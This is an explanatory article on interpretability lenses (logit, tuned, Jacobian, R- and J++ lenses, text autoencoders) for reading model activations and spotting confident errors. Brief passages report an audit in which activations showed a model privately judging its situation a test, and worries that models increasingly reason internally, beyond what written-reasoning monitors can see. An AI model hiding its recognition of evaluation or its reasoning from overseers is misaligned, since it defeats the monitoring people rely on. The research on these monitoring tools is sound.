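# Reading a Model's Internal Activations to Debug Prompts and Catch Confident Errors

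## What happens inside a model before an answer appears

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. To make each prediction, it computes a long series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, which a chat window doesn't show. Tools can now turn activations into readouts such as a ranked list of words or a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong. Developers hope to use these readouts to find out why a prompt fails and to catch false answers that the model states confidently.

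*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports one such answer. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. When only a few sample questions came first, the model gave the right answer, hydrogen chloride, both in its most probable output and in five more outputs generated with some randomness. The researchers then put a preamble before the question, written in the voice of a child who wanted help with the tricky parts of a big school project. This time the model answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98, and the measured disagreement between repeated samples was practically zero.

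A reader has little reason to doubt that reply, because it is short and sounds like chemistry (hydrochloric acid does release hydrogen when it reacts with many metals). If a developer had checked the reply before sending it, its probability and the repeated samples would both have wrongly suggested that it was correct. Asking again without the preamble would have exposed the problem, but only a developer who already suspected the preamble would have tried that. The remaining option is to inspect the model's computation, and knowing what to inspect requires some idea of how a model gets from a prompt to a word.

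### From prompt to next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for looking inside models. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a component called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at one position. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a teaching page for a course on the subject, writes the process as a running sum:

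$$x_1 = x_0 + \text{attention}_1(x_0) + \text{MLP}_1(x_0)$$

and so on up the stack. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector works as a running state for its position, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the value of that state at one layer and one position. At the first layer it holds little more than the identity of the current token, as Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. By the last layer, a single multiplication by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, yields a score for every token in the vocabulary.

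These scores are logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token *t* with logit *z*,

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only three candidates for the next token, "gas", "chloride" and "ions", with logits of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Only the gaps between logits matter, and quite modest gaps produce impressive probabilities: against a single rival, a lead of 3.9 is enough for 0.98. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. It describes which token is likely to come next after this particular text.

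The model does this work in two phases. In the first, called prompt reading or prefill, it processes the whole prompt before producing any output. Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The unembedding step applies at every position, so the model predicts a next token after each token of the prompt, even where the next token is already there. Novices in a workshop taught by Lincroft and colleagues found this confusing, understandably, since a chat window doesn't show these predictions. Only the prediction at the last position is used for the reply. In the second phase, generation, software takes one token from that prediction, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Because no position can draw on later ones, the prompt's activations do not change as the reply grows. In practice, the software stores what it needs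 from them and computes only the new position.

For the hydrochloric acid question, this means that the school project had already affected the activations before the model produced the first word of its answer. A developer who can read those activations can inspect them before any wrong answer appears.

### What it means for a model to have committed

People who work on these tools often say a model has "committed" to an answer, but they use the word for events that happen at quite different times.

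Sometimes they mean that the top prediction has settled inside a single pass. Applying the unembedding step early, at intermediate layers, gives a provisional prediction for each layer. In Northeastern University's example, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and the provisional next word is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet". The settling layer is the one after which the top candidate no longer changes. One can identify it only after the pass ends, because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place later, as Lincroft and colleagues warn.

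A token can also count as a commitment once the software has picked it and appended it to the text. Every later prediction then depends on it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model follows an initial mistake with increasingly elaborate false explanations. The model may still write a correction, but the mistaken token remains in the text it is continuing.

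An answer is released when it reaches a user or triggers an action, after which nobody can withhold it. Until then it is text on the developer's own machine, and discarding it wastes some computation and adds some delay. In the experiment with the school project, answers were at most ten tokens long. A second run without the preamble would have taken about as much computation as the first, and it would have left the developer with two conflicting answers, "hydrogen gas" and "hydrogen chloride". Even a developer who knew no chemistry could have seen that one of them needed checking.

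The same holds when a model's output is an instruction to send an email or delete a file, since the instruction does nothing until other software carries it out. A chat product that displays each token as soon as the model produces it has no such delay. If a developer holds answers back even briefly, a warning can still be in time even when it arrives long after the prediction has settled.

### Measuring confidence

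A warning needs something to go on, and the usual starting point is the model's confidence. That word covers at least three different measurements.

The most direct measure of confidence is token probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues use the probability of the answer's first token, because later tokens often get high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. This is reasonable in general but works poorly for the case above, because "hydrogen gas" and "hydrogen chloride" begin with the same word. If the first token was "hydrogen", as it probably was, the 0.98 applies equally to the right answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answer's tokens would help. If "hydrogen" had 0.98 and "gas" had 0.60 after it, the whole answer would have about 0.59. For this answer, the evidence of confidence comes from the agreement among the repeated samples.

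Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which anyone can do even when the model's internals are closed. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answered 57.2% of questions correctly but stated confidence at the top of the scale for 97.7% of them. A hybrid method uses the probabilities of the digits the model might write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a decimal, then averages over the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, counting a 9 as 0.95, an 8 as 0.85 and so on. With a probability of 0.7 on 9 and 0.3 on 8, the result is 0.92. This method, too, is called "token probability", which is confusing because it uses the probabilities of the model's statement about an answer, not those of the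 answer itself.

Agreement across samples measures confidence without requiring the model to state it. If the model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness, and eight replies agree, confidence is 0.8. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the replies by meaning, so that "H₂" and "hydrogen gas" count as one answer. It is zero when every reply falls in a single group. The drawback is that the model has to generate ten answers for each one it sends.

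None of these is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence, and the probability that OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini gives to "True" when asked about its own answer. On 50 graduate-level science questions, their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19. These are all weak, and the differences between them mean little with so few questions. On 50 problems from a mathematics contest, the model was nearly always wrong. It gave a usable confidence figure for only three of them, and those figures averaged 0.92.

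### Calibration and AUROC

One can judge any of these measures by checking whether its values are accurate at face value or whether they rank answers usefully.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of its answers with confidence 0.9 are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have confidence 0.9 and the other 40 have confidence 0.6. If 42 of the 60 are right, that group's accuracy is 0.70 and its gap is 0.20. If 24 of the 40 are right, that group's gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

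AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have error scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong-right pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on the scores' order.

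The example also shows that a respectable AUROC doesn't rule out a bad miss. A developer who holds back every answer scored above 0.4 stops one wrong answer and one right one, but sends out the wrong answer scored 0.3. Simhi and colleagues argue in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that ranking measures don't capture wrong answers given with high certainty.

In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on activations separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the model's token probabilities in a single pass reached 0.701, and the best of several of these classifiers, called probes, reached 0.837.

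Models tend to overstate their confidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites a growing body of work that finds this overconfidence to be systematic, and sometimes greater after reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the wrong answers themselves to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank scores nothing.

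### What counts as confidently wrong

An answer is confidently wrong if it is wrong and the model either gives it high probability or repeats it consistently when asked again. There is no natural cut-off for "high", so Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues chose the one that minimizes the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They computed it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes it stricter. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers still scored above the cut-off, and the model had answered all of those questions correctly without the preamble.

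The researchers found the problem worse in models tuned to follow instructions. In the basic version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter open model, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or more, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. These errors also don't look random. When the researchers replaced the child's preamble with a story about two students sitting a test, basic Mistral's confident errors on trivia questions overlapped by 28% between the two prompts, compared with 5% for random sets of its errors of the same size.

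A model can give a confident wrong answer whether or not it has the right one available. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call the error certainty misalignment when the model has the right answer available but contradicts it with high certainty, and an uninformed guess when the model lacks the right answer but is certain anyway. The two look the same to a user, but someone inspecting activations might be able to tell them apart, because the model has the right answer stored only in the first case.

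An uncertain wrong answer is easier to deal with because ordinary measures can flag its low probability or the disagreement among its samples. Even then, the measures may conflict. When asked who wrote the song "The Climb", the basic Llama model named Miley Cyrus, who sang it, with a probability of 0.42 and a semantic entropy of practically zero. The probability suggests that the answer was uncertain, even though the entropy suggests that it was confident.

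Some wrong answers would be right for a different question. Asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, instruction-tuned Mistral answered "J.K. Rowling", who wrote it, with a probability of 0.99. The output alone cannot show whether the model took "published" to mean "wrote" or went wrong in some other way. If it did misread the question, the prompt needs fixing, and supplying better facts would not help. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. The same researchers count "Molly Parker" as a confident error for who played the mother in *Lost in Space* because their answer key lists June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. Parker played the part in the 2018 remake. They discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors with filters for synonyms, spelling and the like, but those filters would not catch this kind of ambiguity, so some of their confident errors are probably not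 errors.

### Who can inspect activations, and why more people want to

Reading activations requires access to the model as it runs. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that define it, has this access. They don't need their own hardware, because PatchLens works in a browser on models that the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, runs remotely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for reading activations as words, with an online demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Only the companies that run closed models can read those models' activations. Anthropic read Claude Opus 4.6's activations before releasing it, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe cases in that audit where the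 readouts indicated that the model had classified its situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. A business that buys access to a closed model gets the text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not the activations.

Developers have been able to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Interest in reading activations has grown as this written reasoning has come to look less dependable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that Anthropic has become more concerned that reading it will stop working well, because more of a model's thinking happens internally without appearing in words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder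 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted towards tools that could help with safety work now or within about 18 months.

This is a concern about the future from a team that builds the tools in question, and it isn't evidence that reading activations will make up for what written reasoning stops revealing. Lindsey is also worried mainly about misbehaviour, not mistakes in chemistry. But short factual answers have always had this problem. The answer "Hydrogen gas" came with no written reasoning to check, so if anything in that run could have warned a developer, it was in the activations.

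## Turning intermediate states into words

A person can't tell from the raw numbers in an activation whether a model is heading toward "hydrogen gas". One way to read an activation is to use a lens, a tool that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and look at the tokens that score highest. The main lenses all finish with the model's own output step but differ in what they do to the activation before that.

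### The logit lens

At the end of a pass, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the activation at the last layer, $h_L$:

$$P = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_L))$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token, and norm rescales the vector to a standard size. A token's logit is the product of its row and the rescaled vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. The logit lens puts the activation from an earlier layer, $h_\ell$, into the same formula:

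$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

It comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2. It isn't obvious that this should work. Because each layer adds to the running vector, the final activation is the earlier one plus all the later updates:

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L$$

The logit lens leaves out the remaining layers' updates. This does little harm near the end, where few remain. At earlier layers, the lens also relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer, which nothing guarantees. A model could rotate its vectors at each layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would give exactly the same answers, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models mostly keep the same coordinates. First, a layer only adds to what is already there, so leaving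 the coordinates alone is the easiest thing for it to learn. Second, training usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

In GPT-2, the readouts tended to be nonsense in some of the earliest layers, then words of the right grammatical kind, and then good guesses. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess for the next token at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". Intermediate guesses are often wrong but sensible, which is part of why the tool is useful.

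### The tuned lens

The logit lens is often brittle, according to Belrose and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They add a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust only the correction, until each layer's readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens did. The method fits their view that each layer makes a small update to a provisional prediction of the next token. It is a good choice for finding the layer where that prediction settles.

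The tuned lens may be less useful to a developer who wants to know how the model reached its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic) compares several lenses on a question that the model had to answer in two steps, first "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the model. "Mars" appeared only in some layers, and lower in the rankings.

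The training objective explains this. If an early activation already shows that the answer will be a colour, the best available prediction is a likely colour. The tuned lens learns to make that prediction whether or not the model has identified which planet the question is about. A developer could easily read the early "red" as evidence that the model had already computed its answer. If the model had identified the wrong planet, the developer would need to see that planet's name, but the tuned lens would tend to rank the wrong colour above it.

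In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's correction hardly depends on the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector $b_\ell$, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost identical readouts there. The tuned lens predicts better at those depths because it adds the same constant to every input.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on how small changes to the activation $h_\ell$ affect the final activation. Suppose we nudge one coordinate of $h_\ell$, run the remaining layers, and measure how far each coordinate of the final activation moves per unit of nudge. Repeating this for every coordinate of $h_\ell$ fills a square table, the Jacobian matrix. Multiplying a small nudge by this matrix gives the approximate change in the final activation. In practice, software computes the same numbers by backpropagation, which training also uses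 to find how each weight affects the error.

One such matrix describes one pair of positions in one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts, over the positions $t$ where the nudge could occur, and over every position $t'$ from there to the end of the text:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The J-lens applies this average matrix to the activation before the output step:

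$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The formula is also a considerable simplification, because a Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole activation, as if the remaining layers were a single linear step.

A toy model with two coordinates and three tokens shows the difference that $J$ can make. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". The activation is $h$ = (0, 2), and we ignore normalization. The logit lens takes the dot product of each row with $h$, which gives scores of 0, 2 and −2. Their exponentials are about 1, 7.39 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 12% for "spider", 87% for "eight" and 2% for "the".

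Now suppose that the later layers swap the two coordinates:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (2, 0)$$

The scores become 2, 0 and −2, and "spider" now gets the 87%. If the prompt asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the logit lens would suggest that the model had already reached its answer, while the J-lens, applied to the same activation, would suggest that it had only identified the animal. The J-lens is right in the toy model because the swap is built into it. In a real model, the J-lens is right only to the extent that the average matrix describes what the later layers do.

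### Why average, and over what

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things, the general tendency of an activation to make the model say some word and the use that one prompt makes of it. In the toy example, a prompt about legs has later layers that turn "spider" into "eight". Nudging the second coordinate would then also push the output towards "eight", and the matrix for that prompt might be

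$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_A h = (2, 3)$$

With this matrix, "eight" has the highest probability, at 73%. Suppose that in another prompt the same nudge makes "eight" less likely by the same amount, so that the 1.5 becomes −1.5. The average of the two matrices is the plain swap, which puts "spider" back at 87%. Real prompts won't cancel this neatly, but averaging shrinks effects peculiar to a few prompts and keeps those that most prompts share.

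Including later positions also helps the J-lens detect facts that a model retrieves before it uses them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, explains that in the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts such as "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it has read that the sentence is about sport. The next word is "plays", so a readout limited to the next word could easily miss "basketball". But a small push towards "basketball" at "Jordan" makes the model more likely to say it after "of", and the J-lens average counts that effect. The review notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later positions.

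The same review also explains why a Jacobian should work better than a fitted correction like the tuned lens. A fitted correction uses whatever tends to occur with a concept, including things the model computes only in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

I find no reason to doubt the intuition, but the mathematics doesn't separate the two so cleanly.

 

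If activations followed a bell curve in every direction, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ maps an activation to the average of the final activations that follow it. The left side is the average of the local slopes, and the right side is the slope a regression would find. Using derivatives therefore can't fully explain the J-lens's advantage. But real activations don't follow a bell curve, and a final activation also depends on the rest of the prompt. A regression would wrongly credit some of that influence to $h$. The lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens matches the prediction at one position and the J-lens averages over all later ones. It isn't clear how much each difference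 contributes.

By the formula, a word in a J-lens list means that, on average over many other texts, activations like this one make the model more likely to produce the word now or later. The model may never produce it in the text at hand. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says less literally that the model has such a word "on its mind".

### What appears at which depth

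In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 silently. Its output contained only the copied sentence. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". At the earlier readable layers, the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" at still later ones. In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

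This pattern is typical of that model. In about the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, they tend to contain intermediate concepts, and the same word often ranks first at several neighbouring positions. In the final layers, the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens all converge on the next token, so a developer who looks only there will learn little that the output doesn't already show.

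The boundaries come from statistics of the J-lens, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a check that didn't depend on it. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something in the model does change at that depth, but a better lens might still be able to read something in the earlier layers.

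Even in the middle layers, the words cover only a small part of an activation. Typically, about 25 of the directions that the J-lens associates with tokens are active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. At some positions the top words make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these words are noise or reflect concepts that no single token can name.

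### What it costs to fit one

The logit lens needs no fitting, but fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the activation. Anthropic's recipe uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, so a model whose activations have 5,000 coordinates would need five million backward passes, although software can run many of them together. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts, which would need only 50,000 passes, were enough to beat both older lenses, and that more prompts helped only modestly.

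That lets people outside the large companies use the method. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that fitting a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs with four prompts. The result seemed reasonable, though the reviewer didn't check it very hard. After fitting, each readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer. Many developers won't have to fit a lens themselves, because *jacobian lens*, a public collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has lenses already fitted to particular open models.

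### How the lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate word in advance. The word was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. Some prompts needed two facts in succession, some were in other languages, and some were arithmetic with several operations. Others contained a misspelled word, evoked a concept without naming it, or broke off halfway through a rhyming couplet.

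A lens scored a hit at $k$ if the intermediate word appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. The researchers combined the hit rates for different values of $k$ into a single score, with 1 meaning that the lens always ranked the right word first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-fact questions and unnamed concepts, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest. It found almost none of the intermediate words for unnamed concepts and couplets, because it concentrates on the next token, and the token after the readout position in those sets was a full stop or a line break.

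The ranking reverses when the goal is to predict the model's next token: the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues count this in the J-lens's favour, because they didn't design it to predict the output. They also support the J-lens with causal tests. On the two-fact questions, deleting its direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction, and swapping one concept for another also worked more often with the J-lens.

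These scores probably overstate how useful all the lenses would be to a developer. A hit at any layer counts, and the team generally sampled 25 layers, so a hit at $k$ = 10 means that the right word was somewhere among up to 250 entries, many of them repeats. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a developer debugging an unfamiliar prompt doesn't.

### Replications

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated much of this on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. They had to write new test questions because the model was weaker. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* counts the tests on other languages and on misspelled words as successful. It also counts the test on unnamed concepts as successful despite poor scores, because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than other words. Swapping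 concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. Telling the model to keep something in mind was moderately successful at making it show up in the readouts. The bands of layers also appeared, but they were less distinct.

The couplet and arithmetic results failed to replicate, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes in the experiment or to the weaker model. The two-fact questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate word changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are so closely related that pushing on one also pushes on the other. The reviewer still accepts Anthropic's core claims, which seems fair for the general phenomenon on this evidence. But a developer using Qwen 3.6 27B has less reason to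 trust a readout of intermediate steps in arithmetic.

A small amateur replication on two versions of GPT-2 went worse. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Fitting it on more text did not help. Much of this agrees with Anthropic's results, where the J-lens also did worst at next-token prediction. But in the replication, the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because the method averages over later positions. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the logit lens works unusually well on it, and the replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, which the J-lens is meant to find.

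Model size seems to matter. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, gives scores on the same kinds of test for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The J-lens scored 0.039 on couplets and 0.053 on unnamed concepts, compared with 0.031 and 0.003 for the logit lens. Although the J-lens scored higher on both, neither lens would be much use for such tasks in so small a model.

### Cleaner readouts from early layers

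If the J-lens produces only noise from the first third of a model, either those layers hold nothing that words could express or the lens fails to read what they hold. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens. It uses a single linear step to approximate all the layers between an activation and the output, and the approximation gets worse as the number of layers grows. The errors they measured in the open model Qwen3-8B were larger for activations further from the output.

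*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* addresses the problem in the backward pass. Backpropagation multiplies together the local slopes of every layer it passes through, so errors can build up on the way to the early layers. The R-lens replaces some of these slopes using rules from *RelP*, a method for finding which model components are responsible for a behaviour. One rule treats the scale factor in normalization as a constant, and another treats the curved activation function in the MLP as a fixed multiplier.

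A third rule applies where the MLP multiplies two numbers. If they are 3 and 4, the output is 12. Multiplying each number by its local slope credits 12 to each, or 24 in all. The rule halves both shares so that they add up to 12. None of these rules changes the model's output, because they apply only while fitting the lens.

The R-lens's main advantage over the J-lens is that concepts become readable at earlier layers. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At "Jordan", the R-lens listed "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never listed it at that position. The R-lens's lists for early layers also contained far fewer meaningless fragments.

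The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models in the comparison. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In most cases the same concept appears in the J-lens a few layers later, so the R-lens is mostly useful for following a computation from layer to layer. There are exceptions, such as "Verona", where the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5 and the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

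The averaging may also add noise, because it gives every position equal weight. Yan and colleagues got significantly better readouts of intermediate concepts by keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions where a nudge had the strongest effect on the output. The J++ lens, from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens.

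Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their tests, though they present this as an early, informal result. It is unclear whether they and Yan's team are discarding the same positions, since a strong effect and a clean readout are different criteria.

Scores from these projects are hard to compare because each group chose its own prompts, models and scoring. The R-lens comparison, for example, averages hits over layers, which is stricter than counting a hit at any layer. A guide to the many lens variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), refers readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark made for such lenses, for the kinds of task a lens should handle well.

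### From single tokens to sentences

A lens of this kind can list only single tokens, however well someone fits it. If a model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the lens can't list the whole word. In Claude, the concept of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, appears as separate entries for "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The lists also don't show how concepts relate. If a model were choosing between "hydrogen", "gas" and "chloride", a chemist might see all three in one list but couldn't tell from it which the model favoured, or even that they were alternatives.

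The model's vocabulary therefore partly determines what a lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including several that mean "what does this mean". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that these tokens appear in J-lens readouts for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. A model without such a token might do the same thing internally, but a J-lens readout would have no token to represent it.

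Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with what they call a template lens. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages leading up to each one without using it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of the passages for each word $w$, to get $\mu_w$, and computed a direction for that word:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Subtracting the overall average $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the most variable ones from dominating ($\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable). The resulting direction separates the moments just before $w$ from those before other words. This works for words of any length, but someone has to list them beforehand. Because the method relies on what the model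 is about to output, it has some of the tuned lens's faults.

Natural language autoencoders do away with the list. An autoencoder is a system that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower form, and here the narrower form is text. One part, $V$, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second part, $R$, receives only the description and has to reconstruct the activation. Training aims to make the reconstruction error small:

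$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The output can be a full sentence, which is useful for findings like the one in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, that the model had classified its situation as a test. Readers would have to infer more from a list containing "test" and "fake".

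Gurnee and colleagues note that methods like this require substantially more resources than the J-lens and can produce statements with no basis in the activation. Such statements are unsurprising because the training objective scores the reconstruction as a whole and doesn't check each statement. A description of the hydrochloric acid prompt might correctly mention a child, a school project and a chemistry question but name the wrong gas. If the gas accounts for only a small part of the activation, the mistake would hardly affect the reconstruction error. A false detail in a fluent sentence also looks the same as a true one, whereas failed J-lens readouts in early layers often contain fragments such as "euw" or "zinho" that alert the reader.

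## Inspecting a prompt while the model reads it

A lens produces one list of words for each layer at each position. For a 200-token prompt on a model with 64 layers, that makes 12,800 lists, and anyone who browses them freely will find a word to support almost any theory about the prompt. A sensible way to narrow the search is to reproduce the fault, find a small change that removes it, and only then read the lists, as in ordinary software debugging.

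### The workflow, with a fictional example

Suppose a grocery delivery company uses a language model to sort customers' messages. The prompt lists four numbered departments, and the model must answer with the number of the right one. Department 2 handles the website and department 3 handles food quality. When a customer writes "There was a bug in my order," the model answers "2". The company and all the readouts and results for it below are fictional and only illustrate the steps.

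The answer "2" alone doesn't show why the model chose that department. The model may have taken "bug" to mean a software fault or "order" to mean the ordering system. It may also favor department 2 because most of the sample answers in the prompt are 2.

The developer first reproduces the failure on an open model, using the complete prompt, including the sample answers. Suppose the open model gives the wrong answer, "2", in 17 of 20 runs. If it had always given the correct answer, "3", there would have been no failure to inspect.

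The developer next finds a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one small respect and get different answers. If the developer changes "bug" to "beetle" and the model answers "3" every time, the word "order" and the sample answers can't be the whole explanation, because both prompts contain them. The developer can also compare the readouts from the two prompts. Without that comparison, finding "website" in a list would prove little, because the word might appear there whatever the customer wrote.

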